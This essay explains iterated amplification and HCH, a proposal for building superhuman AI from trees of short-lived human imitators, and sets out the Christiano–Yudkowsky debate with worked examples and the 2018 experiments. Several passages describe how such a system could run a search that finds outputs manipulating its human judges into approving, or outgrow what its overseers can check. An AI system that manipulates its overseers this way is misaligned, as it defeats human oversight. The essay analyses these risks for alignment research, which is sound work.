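# Can many short-lived human imitators add up to superhuman reasoning? The objections, the replies and the evidence

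## Trees of short-lived human imitators: the proposal and the case against it

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person could do, or even check, unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out its main ideas in posts from 2016 onwards, and in 2018 he and two colleagues tried it on small problems at the AI company OpenAI. The proposal starts with a bounded imitator, a model that answers questions as a particular person would after a short, fixed time of thought, such as ten minutes or a day. Thousands or billions of copies divide a hard question into pieces that each copy can work on in that time, then combine their answers. Christiano hoped such a group could become far more capable than the person it imitates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that it could do so and stay trustworthy.

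A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check whether a photograph shows a cat, but nobody can judge a transit system design or an economic policy within a reasonable time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks that are this hard to judge. Developers usually handle such tasks by rewarding a measurable proxy for the goal. A strong learner will then keep optimizing the proxy after it stops tracking the goal, for instance by manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied.

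Imitation looked like a way around this. A model that copies a person has no score to maximize, and an exact copy of a decent person has that person's intentions. Yudkowsky grants this in the critique that MIRI published in 2018, and calls it the central interesting idea of Christiano's scheme. But a copy can do no more than the original. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explainer of the scheme, says the remaining advantages are that a copy can run much faster than the person and that many copies can run at once.

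### A person who can consult copies of himself

Christiano named the idealised version of the group HCH in a January 2016 post, which he reissued as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In the thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that contains itself, as the process does. Nobody could build it, but Christiano offered it as the most precise way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

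Readers of the post asked where the regress stops. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. One commenter proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can and split the rest into easier questions, perhaps with a note of how often someone has split them already. This rule also matters to the definition, because Christiano agreed that if the questions never become simple enough to answer, many different patterns of answers satisfy the definition, and some may be bad. The commenter who raised this problem imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

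A small example shows how the tree divides the work. Suppose a client tells Hugh that her eleven-year-old diesel car has failed its inspection, that the repair costs £900, and that she may buy another car instead. Hugh asks one copy of himself what an eleven-year-old small diesel will cost to run and maintain over three years. He asks another what it will cost to buy a five-year-old small car, run it for three years and sell it. The second copy knows enough to answer directly, and returns £9,300. The first splits his question, asking one further copy what parts are likely to fail and what they cost, and another what fuel, insurance and tax come to. They return £1,200 and £5,400, so he returns £6,600. Hugh adds the £900 repair, compares £7,500 with £9,300, and advises the client to repair her car.

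Five Hughs have worked on this, and only the one at the top has seen the client's question. The copy who prices spare parts doesn't know that anyone is thinking of buying a car. He doesn't need to know, because his task is a self-contained subtask, which a worker can solve without knowing the larger task it serves. Hugh at the top sees two totals and none of the reasoning behind them. A worker's context is everything he can see, and the contexts here barely overlap.

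Suppose the client mentions that she is about to move to a city that charges old diesel cars for driving in the centre. Hugh, at the top, knows about the move. The copy who adds up the taxes would think of the charge if he knew about the move too, but someone has to pass that fact down two levels. Otherwise the tree may give bad advice even though every member has answered his own question sensibly.

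### Training an approximation

Nobody can run an endless tree, so the practical scheme builds towards one by repeating two steps. In amplification, a person H receives a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model A, and uses their replies to compose an answer. In distillation, a new model learns to produce H's answers without consulting the copies. The new model then replaces A, and the cycle repeats. Cotra writes this loop as A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). At the start A answers at random, so H ignores it and the first distilled model learns to imitate H working alone. From the second round on, the copies of A give H some useful help.

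Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose neural network suggests moves. A search procedure runs the network many times to find better moves than it would suggest alone, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas the only standard in Christiano's scheme is H's judgement in picking subquestions and combining the answers.

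In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop works as a training method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of expert demonstrations of how to split a problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. The result supports the claim that a model can learn to do the work of a growing team. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open whether people can split up questions that matter, because a hand-written program stood in for H.

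Distillation also discards the tree, so the finished model answers in one go, by whatever internal procedure training produced. HCH is thus a target for the training, and a trained system can fall short of it. Christiano noted that a version of HCH built on a prediction algorithm can be no more capable than that algorithm, and doubted that it would be as capable.

The proposal is appealing because the imitated group grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. Suppose H puts two subquestions to the model in every round, and the initial model contributes nothing. After the first round, the model imitates one person. After the second, it imitates one person with two helpers, which makes three people, and after the third, it imitates seven. According to a commenter on Cotra's explainer, the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds. A hundred rounds give roughly 2¹⁰⁰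 members, or about 10³⁰, and if each of them thinks for a day, the group has thought for more than 10²⁷ years in total. Each round of training still involves only one person and two calls to a model, but the whole gain depends on distillation losing little each time.

A much smaller tree, with ten levels and members who each get a day and ten questions, would still have about 1.1 billion members and do three million years of thinking. Asked about such a tree, Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could pass on references to material. He added that most people were less optimistic. The questioner replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

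The members get only a day each because a model learns to imitate from recorded examples, and longer examples are harder to collect. In the critique MIRI published, Yudkowsky reports Christiano's view that a project could not gather enough examples if each one had to cover a month of a person's work. Ten thousand recorded days are about 27 years of one person's thinking, and ten thousand recorded months are more than 800. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up cognitive work, assumed only 15 minutes per worker in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*.

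Because the imitators are short-lived, the recordings never include anything a person can do only after weeks with a subject, so no model can learn it from them. Much of the dispute is about this constraint. Yudkowsky was willing to say that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things".

### Weak and strong HCH

In the tree as first defined, now known as weak HCH, one question goes down each branch and one answer comes back. Everything a member needs has to fit into the question. Ought points out that such a tree cannot sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first worker. Strong HCH relaxes these limits in two ways. Members can pass on a reference to material they have not read, which the recipient may open piece by piece or forward unopened. They can also send follow-up questions to a copy they have already consulted. With real workers,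 a new person would have to answer the follow-up from the written record, because the first person's state of mind is gone.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, adds a shared memory that all members can read and write. Zhu also warns that most people who say HCH mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. A critic and a defender may therefore be arguing about different versions.

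### The hope of very long thought

Proponents hope the tree would do as well as one person thinking about the question for an enormously long time. Zhu describes the mechanism as a relay in which one copy makes some progress, writes it down and asks another to carry on. If a relay can do the work of one long-lived thinker, a tree of relays can do the work of a team, and then of a company or an economy.

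The proposal also requires that very long thought be enough to solve hard problems. Zhu argues for this by supposing that someone with an IQ of 180, starting from arithmetic alone, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes a person a hundred times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion, and a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ members has far more thinking time than that. These rates are stipulated, and they are doubtful at the lowest IQs, where a person might stop making progress altogether. Cotra states the underlying assumption as a threshold of general ability, above which a person with enough time, memory and helpers can eventually solve anything that any intelligence could solve.

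Christiano accepts that amplification therefore works no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, and he expects that even people with little time each will converge on good enough answers. But the ladder describes a single long-lived reasoner with an unbroken memory. Most of the objections are to the further claim that many newcomers working from notes can equal such a reasoner.

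### Five objections, in three strengths

Yudkowsky wrote his critique in March 2018, and MIRI published it with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, renewed the criticism, arguing that people are bad at dividing problems in practice. The objections from these and other critics reduce to five claims.

1. No shared understanding: if no member lives long enough to learn a difficult idea, the group never grasps it either.
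2. No shared memory: whatever a member fails to write down is lost when its time runs out, including the feel for a problem that a person builds up over months.
3. No lasting goal: members who see only their own piece will pursue it in ways that do not serve the whole, and nobody keeps hold of the plan.
4. Accumulating errors: the more members a tree has, the likelier it is that one of them gets something wrong and that the mistake travels up to the final answer.
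5. The difficulty of exact imitation: a model that copies a person faithfully enough to inherit their good intentions must already be more capable, and so more dangerous, than the person.

The first four objections vary in meaning with how strongly a critic presses them. The strongest version, that no tree of any size could reason deeply, is hard to defend when applied to strong HCH. Ought observes that a tree whose members can delegate and pass references is computationally universal. Each member could carry out a single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so some pattern of behaviour by the members would compute anything a computer can. A critic can still reply that real people would make a mistake somewhere in the long chain of steps, or that people using their own judgement would never arrive at the right pattern.

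A more modest objection is that the tree can reach superhuman reasoning, but so inefficiently that a less scrupulous rival gets there first. Christiano takes this inefficiency at least as seriously as his critics do. Yudkowsky had asked for a slowdown nearer to twentyfold than to a millionfold, and Christiano answered that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. He proposes distillation to reduce the overhead of running the system, since the finished model does not have to consult anyone, but this leaves open how much computation training would take.

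Yudkowsky objects that the tree might be highly capable and still defeat the purpose of imitating a decent person. People who each carry out one step of a Turing machine can run a program that none of them understands, and their decency then has no influence on what the program does. He called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following rules, without knowing the language.

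An answer to one version of the objection can therefore concede another. Zhu responds to the question of how people without calculus could design a rocket by saying that knowledge would build up in the shared memory of strong HCH while the members worked like ants in a colony. This answers the objection that the task is impossible, but it comes close to the picture Yudkowsky was warning about. Christiano agreed that well-meaning members can together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if capability can grow without such a search. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two sides expected different results and testing them.

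## Can a group understand what none of its members understands?

Christiano once challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a tree of short-lived workers could never do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. In the critique that MIRI published, each member of the group is clever but has only one day, which is enough time to get from arithmetic to algebra. Yudkowsky could not see how such a group would invent the method unless its members were blindly operating some other intelligence that did the thinking.

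His argument rests on four premises.

1. Inventing the method takes a mathematical understanding of calculus.
2. No member can gain that understanding in a day.
3. If no member understands the method, a group that produces it must be carrying out a procedure that no member understands.
4. People's good intentions can steer only what they understand.

Even if every member means well, their intentions therefore do not determine what the group does, and the scheme loses its main attraction.

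Yudkowsky wanted an example of an idea that no intuitive picture could replace, and he chose Hessian-free optimization. Someone who has never studied calculus can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he knew of no comparable picture that would let a person use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if a good one existed, he thought, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He admitted that the example was slightly dated, because engineers had stopped using the method by 2018, but the argument doesn't depend on its popularity.

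### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who reads only English sits in a room with a rulebook and boxes of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the reply the rules prescribe, and passes it back. The people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room, including the rules and the paper, does understand Chinese.

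Yudkowsky agrees with this reply but thinks it has an awkward consequence. If a whole can understand Chinese when none of its parts do, it can also lack kindness when all of its parts are kind. Similarly, if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food doesn't influence the order.

Yudkowsky coined "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" after pressing Christiano to describe what a large group would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and none of them has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky says Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate. Yudkowsky argued that giving the clerks discretion would not help them. A kind clerk could write down a different symbol from the one the rules require, but could not tell whether this made the outcome better or worse.

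### Carrying out a method, explaining it and inventing it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it makes few errors. The error is like the height of a landscape, with one direction for each weight. The gradient is a list of how steeply the ground rises in each of these directions. The simplest training method takes a step straight downhill, measures the gradient again and repeats. This works badly in a long, narrow valley, where the steepest way down points mostly at the opposite wall rather than along the valley floor.

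A better step takes account of curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights change. The Hessian is the full table of curvature, with one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization finds a good step without building this table, by measuring how the gradient changes along a series of well-chosen directions. It usually needs far fewer directions than there are weights.

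If a network with two weights has the error f = w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂², the gradient of the error is (2w₁ + w₂, w₁ + 2w₂). At the point (3, 1), the gradient is (7, 5). One unit away in the direction v = (1, 0), at the point (4, 1), it is (9, 6). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (2, 1), which is the curvature product, the Hessian multiplied by v. The calculation took two gradients and a subtraction. The same procedure in the direction (0, 1) gives (1, 2).

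We can use these products to find the best step (a, b) from (3, 1). The step has to cancel the gradient there, so 2a + b = −7 and a + 2b = −5. The solution is a = −3 and b = −1, which leads to (0, 0), where the error is zero. A step straight downhill would have gone in the direction (−7, −5) and missed that point. With only two weights, the two products together make up the whole Hessian, so the method saves nothing here. It is useful when there are millions of weights.

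Once someone has supplied the formula for the gradient, Yudkowsky's one-day workers can do every calculation in the example. One can double 3 and add 1, another can subtract 7 from 9, and a third can solve the pair of equations. Together they can carry out Hessian-free optimization without having heard of a gradient or knowing that they are training a network.

Someone who can explain the method can also tell when it goes wrong. Suppose there is one weight and the error is w³, whose gradient is 3w². The gradient is 3 at w = 1 and 12 at w = 2, so a worker who follows the recipe reports a curvature of 9, but the correct figure at w = 1 is 6. The recipe fails because the curvature changes between the two points. A worker who knew why the subtraction works would take a much smaller step, to 1.01, where the gradient is 3.0603. Dividing the rise of 0.0603 by the step of 0.01 gives 6.03, which is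 nearly right.

A clever person who knows algebra could probably learn this much in an afternoon. That counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim about metaphors, since "see how much the slope changes when you take a small step" is a fairly good picture of the central trick. But designing a training system takes more knowledge. For example, a designer has to know that where the ground curves downwards, the step that cancels the gradient may lead uphill.

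Inventing the method is much harder than carrying it out. The inventor has to notice that training uses only the Hessian's product with particular directions, so nobody needs the whole Hessian. That requires already knowing what the Hessian is for and why its size is a problem. The worker who subtracts 7 from 9 has no reason to think about either. Yudkowsky's challenge was about inventing the method, so a group that carries out somebody else's instructions does not meet it.

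### A proof about what the tree can compute

Groups of simple workers can in principle carry out any computation. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger works out which problems different versions of HCH could solve. He sorts the versions by complexity class, a set of problems that need similar amounts of time or memory as the questions get longer. He assumes that the person can reliably solve every problem in the class P, which contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. He also assumes that training has worked perfectly, so that the model does exactly what the training rewards.

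Under these assumptions, a model that imitates the person working alone can solve the problems in P. Hubinger originally proved that weak HCH, in which one question goes down each branch and one answer comes back, can solve any problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) extends this to every problem a computer can solve in exponential time, which roughly means that each extra character in the question may multiply the work. Strong HCH, whose members can pass on references to material they have not read, can answer any yes-or-no question that some program is certain to answer eventually.

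In the proofs, the members imitate a Turing machine, which has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a short list of rules. At each step the rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and what state the machine enters. In the improved proof for weak HCH, someone asks a member what state the machine is in after step 500 and what symbol is under the head. The member asks one copy for the state and symbol after step 499, and two others for the symbols to the left and right of the head then. He applies one rule and answers. The copies ask about step 498, and so on back to the start, where every member knows the answer.

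No member of this tree ever holds the whole tape. The questions stay short because a 30-digit number can identify any one of 10³⁰ steps. In strong HCH, members can also pass on a reference to the rest of the tape, which removes the limit on the tape's length.

The proof does not show that a group of practical size would be enough. If every question goes to a fresh copy, following the machine for ten steps can take nearly 14,000 members, though one person with a pencil could do it in a few minutes. Following it for a hundred steps can take more than 10³⁸ members.

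Yudkowsky could accept these proofs, because they describe a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, in which each member looks up one rule and has no idea what the machine is computing. The construction also assumes a machine that already solves the problem. The group can run a program that invents training methods if somebody has written one, but the proofs do not show how people who know only algebra would write it. They therefore refute the claim that no such group could produce deep results at all, and do not resolve Yudkowsky's dilemma between local understanding and blind execution.

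The assumptions are also far from real people and real models. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* observed that a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that becomes intractable at larger sizes, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is the easier problem in theory. Another argued that if no physical machine can efficiently solve problems outside P, no real system will reach the perfect state that the proofs describe. Arguments that a perfectly trained system would be safe would then not cover the systems people build. Under Hubinger's definition, a person who knew the model was perfect could trust its answers but might have no way of checking them.

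### Does longer thought reach a ceiling?

Even a group that understands everything it does could get stuck. Yudkowsky imagines a neural network that plays Go and finds slightly better moves the longer it runs. A naive engineer trains a second network to jump to the state the first one reaches after 100 rounds. He lets the first network continue from there for another 200 rounds, trains the second to jump to that state, and keeps repeating the process. He reasons that the first network was trying to win, so the improved system will be too.

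But suppose the original network stops improving after a while, however long it runs. The engineer has then built a faster way to reach the same mediocre moves. He has also given up any outside signal, such as the results of games, that could tell him whether the moves are still getting better. AlphaGo has such a signal, but Christiano's scheme does not. If the people in it settle on a wrong answer, further thought will not correct it.

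Christiano did not consider this a strong objection because he expects people's answers to be good enough by the time they settle. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* explains this confidence by the view that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks most people are above the threshold of ability that such chains require, and that chimpanzees are below it.

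Yudkowsky concluded from the Go example that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart given unlimited time. He was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do so. But the actual scheme, as he understood it, would start with agents less capable than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

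Yudkowsky's concession about long-lived people separates two possible ceilings. One is the limit of what a person could ever work out, which he seems prepared to grant is high, at least for an able person. The other is the limit of what a series of one-day people could work out from one another's results. The example of the Go network gives no reason to think this second limit is lower, because the network runs continuously and keeps its internal state, so it resembles a single long-lived reasoner more than a tree. The ceiling argument shows that the scheme needs people whose thinking keeps improving, but whether dividing their time into days lowers the ceiling depends on what they can tell each other.

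### Could the tree match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which seemed to come to him without reasoning he could report. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu (2019) asked whether HCH's tree of people could match an AI system that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did. Christiano hoped HCH could know everything such a system knows, so that people could use HCH to supervise it. Zhu readily accepted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

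One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x? Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside another without end, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem.

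A commenter on Zhu's post thought stories like this exaggerate the mystery, and showed that the solution starts with ordinary algebra. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. With a = 2n + 1 and b = 2x, this becomes a² − 2b² = 1, a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions.

The smallest solution in positive whole numbers is a = 3, b = 2. Each solution (a, b) leads to the next, (3a + 4b, 2a + 3b), which gives (17, 12), (99, 70) and (577, 408). The last gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range. The commenter argued that an experienced mathematician could spot the link to Pell's equation within a minute, and Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for years.

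The same commenter cited Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before going to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that nothing simply came to Ramanujan and that he worked out every step. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned a taxi numbered 1729, Ramanujan replied that this was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Berndt, Ramanujan had written this down in a notebook years before. The commenter concluded that Ramanujan thought much as other brilliant mathematicians do, and that anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him.

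This is a good answer to the claim that his insights had no steps. It is less helpful to a group of one-day workers, because it attributes Ramanujan's speed to hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which none of them has. Given the derivation, they could check that 204² = 288 × 289/2 and probably follow the algebra. But the person who first solves the puzzle has to see that a question about house numbers is worth turning into Pell's equation. A tree might get there by trying many transformations and asking other members whether the results resemble any known equation. That would take more work than Ramanujan needed, and how much more would depend on the number of wrong turns.

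Checking a result can be far easier than finding it. *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (Shalyt, Kalisch and colleagues, 2026) collects formulas for fundamental mathematical constants as a test for AI systems, partly because such formulas are concrete and can be checked numerically. A computer can compare a formula's value with the known digits of a constant, but matching digits don't prove the formula or show how anyone found it.

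In another reply in the discussion of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a commenter suggested that the tree could study the theorem-proving system itself, learn how and why it works, and then reason the same way. The commenter found this plausible but doubted Christiano's assumption that the tree would need only a fixed multiple of the work the system does. If the system used a tangled algorithm, the tree might first have to develop a new theory to understand it, such as one of how confident to be in a mathematical statement before anybody has proved it. The tree's work could then grow much faster than the system's.

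Another commenter suggested a less demanding rule, under which the group would reject any system it could not understand with the resources it had. That would protect people from a system that reasons in ways they cannot follow. It might also lead the group to reject a Ramanujan while a less cautious competitor used his theorems.

### Which premise carries the argument

Christiano argued that harmful aims result from specific optimization pressures, such as a process that keeps whatever scores highest, and don't appear just because nobody understands the whole. For example, a thousand clerks can multiply two enormous numbers with no idea what they are doing, but long multiplication has no aims that could conflict with theirs. Christiano never claimed that a system must be well-meaning if its parts are. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimizing, combine them in a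 way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimizing, and repeat the process.

This weakens the conclusion that Yudkowsky can draw from the premise about good intentions. The members' decency doesn't protect against a procedure that none of them understands, but the procedure isn't dangerous for that reason alone. It becomes dangerous if it searches or plans, and inventing something usually takes a search. Suppose the members can't derive a training method, so they generate millions of candidates, keep the ones they approve of most, and vary those. They might end up with an excellent method. But Yudkowsky expected such a search to eventually find outputs that manipulate the judges into approving, because one-day workers of modest intelligence are easy to fool.

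Christiano agrees that such a search would defeat the scheme, so the group has to invent without one. The objection then depends on its third premise, that if no single member understands the method, the group must be following a procedure that no member understands. This doesn't follow, because members can understand different parts of the method. One might understand how to measure a change in slope, and another how to use such measurements to choose a step. A third might know only that the two together make training faster, and what the trained system is for. Each would understand their own part and enough about the others to use them sensibly. Engineers routinely rely on components whose workings they couldn't explain, provided somebody has told them accurately what the components do.

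The argument doesn't depend much on the limit being one day. If the members had a year, the example would fail because they could learn calculus, but Yudkowsky could then choose a subject that takes ten years. Whatever the limit, the group can keep advancing only if no step requires anyone to absorb more than they have time for. A good explanation can greatly reduce what a person has to absorb, as the curvature example suggests. But that example and the street puzzle were easy to divide into pieces because the method already existed. Neither shows that people could have found the right pieces before anyone knew the answer.

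The defenders did not claim to have shown this either. Zhu's FAQ lists, among Christiano's most important open problems, whether people can safely divide up every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors". Christiano thought the dispute was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization as a test because the machine learning of 2018 was nowhere near developing new algorithms. He thought other tasks that looked even harder to him were feasible, but he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky would consider them harder.

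## Ways of dividing a hard question among people who see only a part

Someone new to physics could not learn enough in 15 minutes to explain what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a similar question to show the limits of a single worker. A tree of copies of that worker would provide plenty of help, but someone still has to decide what to ask them. Christiano and Ought worked out several ways to divide a hard question.

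### Asking smaller questions

The simplest way is recursive question answering, which Hugh used to advise the owner of the diesel car. Ought illustrates it with the product 351 × 5019. The worker asks one copy of herself for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, and they return 1,505,700 and 250,950. She asks a third copy to add these numbers and 5,019, and reports the total, 1,761,669. Every copy works on a page that holds one question, the subquestions asked so far and their answers. Each worker has a budget, which keeps the tree of questions finite. She passes part of it on with each subquestion and gets back whatever the copy didn't use.

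Real helpers take time to reply, and a worker can get around the time limit by thinking while waiting for them. Ought preferred to pause the timer and give the page to a different person when the answer arrives, as with follow-up questions in strong HCH.

Multiplication is an easy case because anyone who knows arithmetic can see the pieces before starting. With a less familiar question, the worker at the top may choose the wrong pieces, and then good answers from everyone below her won't help. Ought suggested letting later workers improve any question or answer, with software flagging everything that depended on it. It also suggested letting workers inspect the tree itself. Someone could ask whether any part of the work searched through more than a million options, the kind of hidden search that worried Yudkowsky. But Ought thought this might be circular. A group that could reason about enormous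 computations in small pieces could repair its own faults, but it might have to repair them before it could reason that well.

### Reading a sentence in pieces

In recursive question answering, each worker still reads and understands her own question. Christiano's meta-execution divides up that work too. The worker sees a question such as "What should we do next in situation #1?", where #1 is a reference, as in strong HCH. She can open the reference to see a short text containing more references, start a new copy, send a message to a copy, or reply. In Ought's illustration, a question opens into its first word and the rest of its words, and the first word opens into the letter R and the rest of its letters.

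The group can act on a question that no member has read in full. When a worker decides what to do without opening a reference, her decision doesn't depend on what the reference contains, so the group can reuse it when the contents differ. A text that would confuse or manipulate someone who read all of it may also be harmless in fragments.

A critic asked Christiano how such a group would translate between two languages, and offered a test sentence about "some of the undisciplined children in his class", who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's procedure, the group tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it considers what each half could plausibly mean, and then what each pair of meanings would mean together. Helpers apply the same procedure to each half. They can also ask whether a phrase is an idiom, or look up other sentences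 that use it. The critic had picked the sentence because it had a subtle second reading, and Christiano admitted that the group would have to go much deeper to find it.

The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to cut it. If each piece goes to a fresh helper who again tries every cut, the number of questions triples with each extra word. A 20-word sentence therefore takes 3¹⁹ questions, or about 1.2 billion, not counting the work of comparing meanings. But the sentence contains only 210 stretches of consecutive words, so nearly all of these questions are repeats. A group that saved and reused its answers could do this part of the work with a few hundred questions.

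Saving answers would not supply a concept that every copy lacks. The copies all know what the original person knows, so if that person has never heard of implicature (the linguist's term for what a speaker suggests without stating it), asking another copy doesn't help. A neural network that learns from pairs of translated sentences has no such concept either, but training adjusts all its weights whenever it gets a translation wrong. In a tree of copies, someone has to find which of many small judgements caused the mistake, and each copy sees only a few of them.

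### A library for later workers

Storing answers, which Ought calls caching, is most powerful when combined with references. To find the length of a list, a worker asks whether the list is empty. If it isn't, she asks for the length of the rest of the list after the first item and adds one. She never needs to know what the items are. Software that records how people handled an empty list and a non-empty one can then find the length of any list without consulting anyone.

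Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, carried this much further with a program called Affable. He used it to answer questions about two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Affable could then evaluate every other expression in the language from his recorded steps. His short-lived work had strikingly lasting results, but he already knew the language's very few rules.

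A library can also hold lessons from experience. Suppose a group controls a robot, and the robot knocks over a vase because no member knew that vases break. Someone works out that a note about vases would have changed the decision, and adds one to the library. The next worker who looks up vases finds it. Christiano favoured something similar, in which the group adds each failure to a record of its experience and relies on whatever process makes decisions from that record.

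Recognizing that a bad translation calls for the concept of implicature is much harder than seeing what the group needed to know about the vase, and a group that could work that out would already be doing linguistics. Even if a library defined the derivative for Yudkowsky's one-day workers, each of them would have to spend part of the day learning what derivatives are for. A wrong entry in the library would also mislead everyone who consults it.

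### Workers who improve with each round of training

Defenders can also reply that the one-day limit applies to the person the model first copies, and that the helpers improve beyond that level. After each distillation, the person works with a model that answers as the whole previous group would have. A worker who knows only arithmetic might eventually have an assistant that answers calculus questions immediately. Christiano pictured the improvement as gradual. He said that before anyone trained an AI with an IQ of 200, they would have a trustworthy one with an IQ of 199 to help.

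The group doesn't have to be efficient for this to work. Christiano and colleagues argue that ten copies who together do only 10% better than one copy still give the model something to learn from. If every round brought a 10% gain and distillation lost nothing, 25 rounds would multiply the model's ability almost eleven times. If each distillation lost 5% of what the group could do, the same 25 rounds would only triple it. A 10% loss would more than cancel the gain, and the model would get slightly worse every round. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure general ability on a scale like this.

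Distillation also requires the model to learn to answer every kind of question the group asks along the way, which can be harder than learning the original task. A network can learn to translate without being able to analyse grammar, but Christiano's translation procedure depends on questions about grammar and meaning. The critic also gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule, where a network might learn a shortcut while the tree would work through the quantum mechanics. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on his scheme. He said an enormous tree could make the prediction easily, but with distillation between the levels, many branches would get stuck on questions the model couldn't learn to answer.

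After a few rounds, the helpers no longer imitate a single person. A person still coordinates them, but they reproduce the answers of a team, and they can immediately answer questions that the person could not work out in a day. Christiano and colleagues considered it an advantage that such a model might learn rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole, since solving it in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But the model could then understand something that no member of the group understood.

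The reply that repeated training makes a huge tree of one-day people practical is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show that such a tree would succeed. If distillation is perfectly faithful, the final model gives the same answers as the tree, only faster. If the tree could never invent Hessian-free optimization, the model can't either. If the model outdoes the tree, it has learned something that nobody demonstrated, and the fact that it started out as a copy of a decent person is no longer a reason to trust it.

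### What the 2018 experiments tested

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues show this process working where the right way to divide the problem is known. In one of their five tasks, the model receives a permutation of 64 items, which is a rule that sends each item to a place in the list. The model must work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. A hand-written program stands in for the person and halves the number of steps. To find the result of 13 steps, for example, it asks for the result of six, asks for six more from there, and looks up the last step.

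At first the program can answer only questions about two or three steps, which it can look up for itself. Once the model has learned to copy those answers, the program can use it for questions about four to seven steps. After the model learns these too, the program can answer questions about eight to fifteen steps, and so on up to 63. At each stage the program with its helpers was a little more accurate than the model learning to copy it.

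To limit the number of demonstrations they needed from the program, the researchers trained a second model to predict which subquestions it would ask and how it would combine the replies. This model then replaced the program and produced most of the training data, so they consulted the program itself only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Each question took about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

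The program for finding the shortest path through a network asked the model for the first step of the route, then got an alternative, either by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It kept whichever seemed better by the model's estimates of distance. So a subquestion doesn't have to be smaller than the question it helps answer, as long as comparing two answers is easier than finding a good one.

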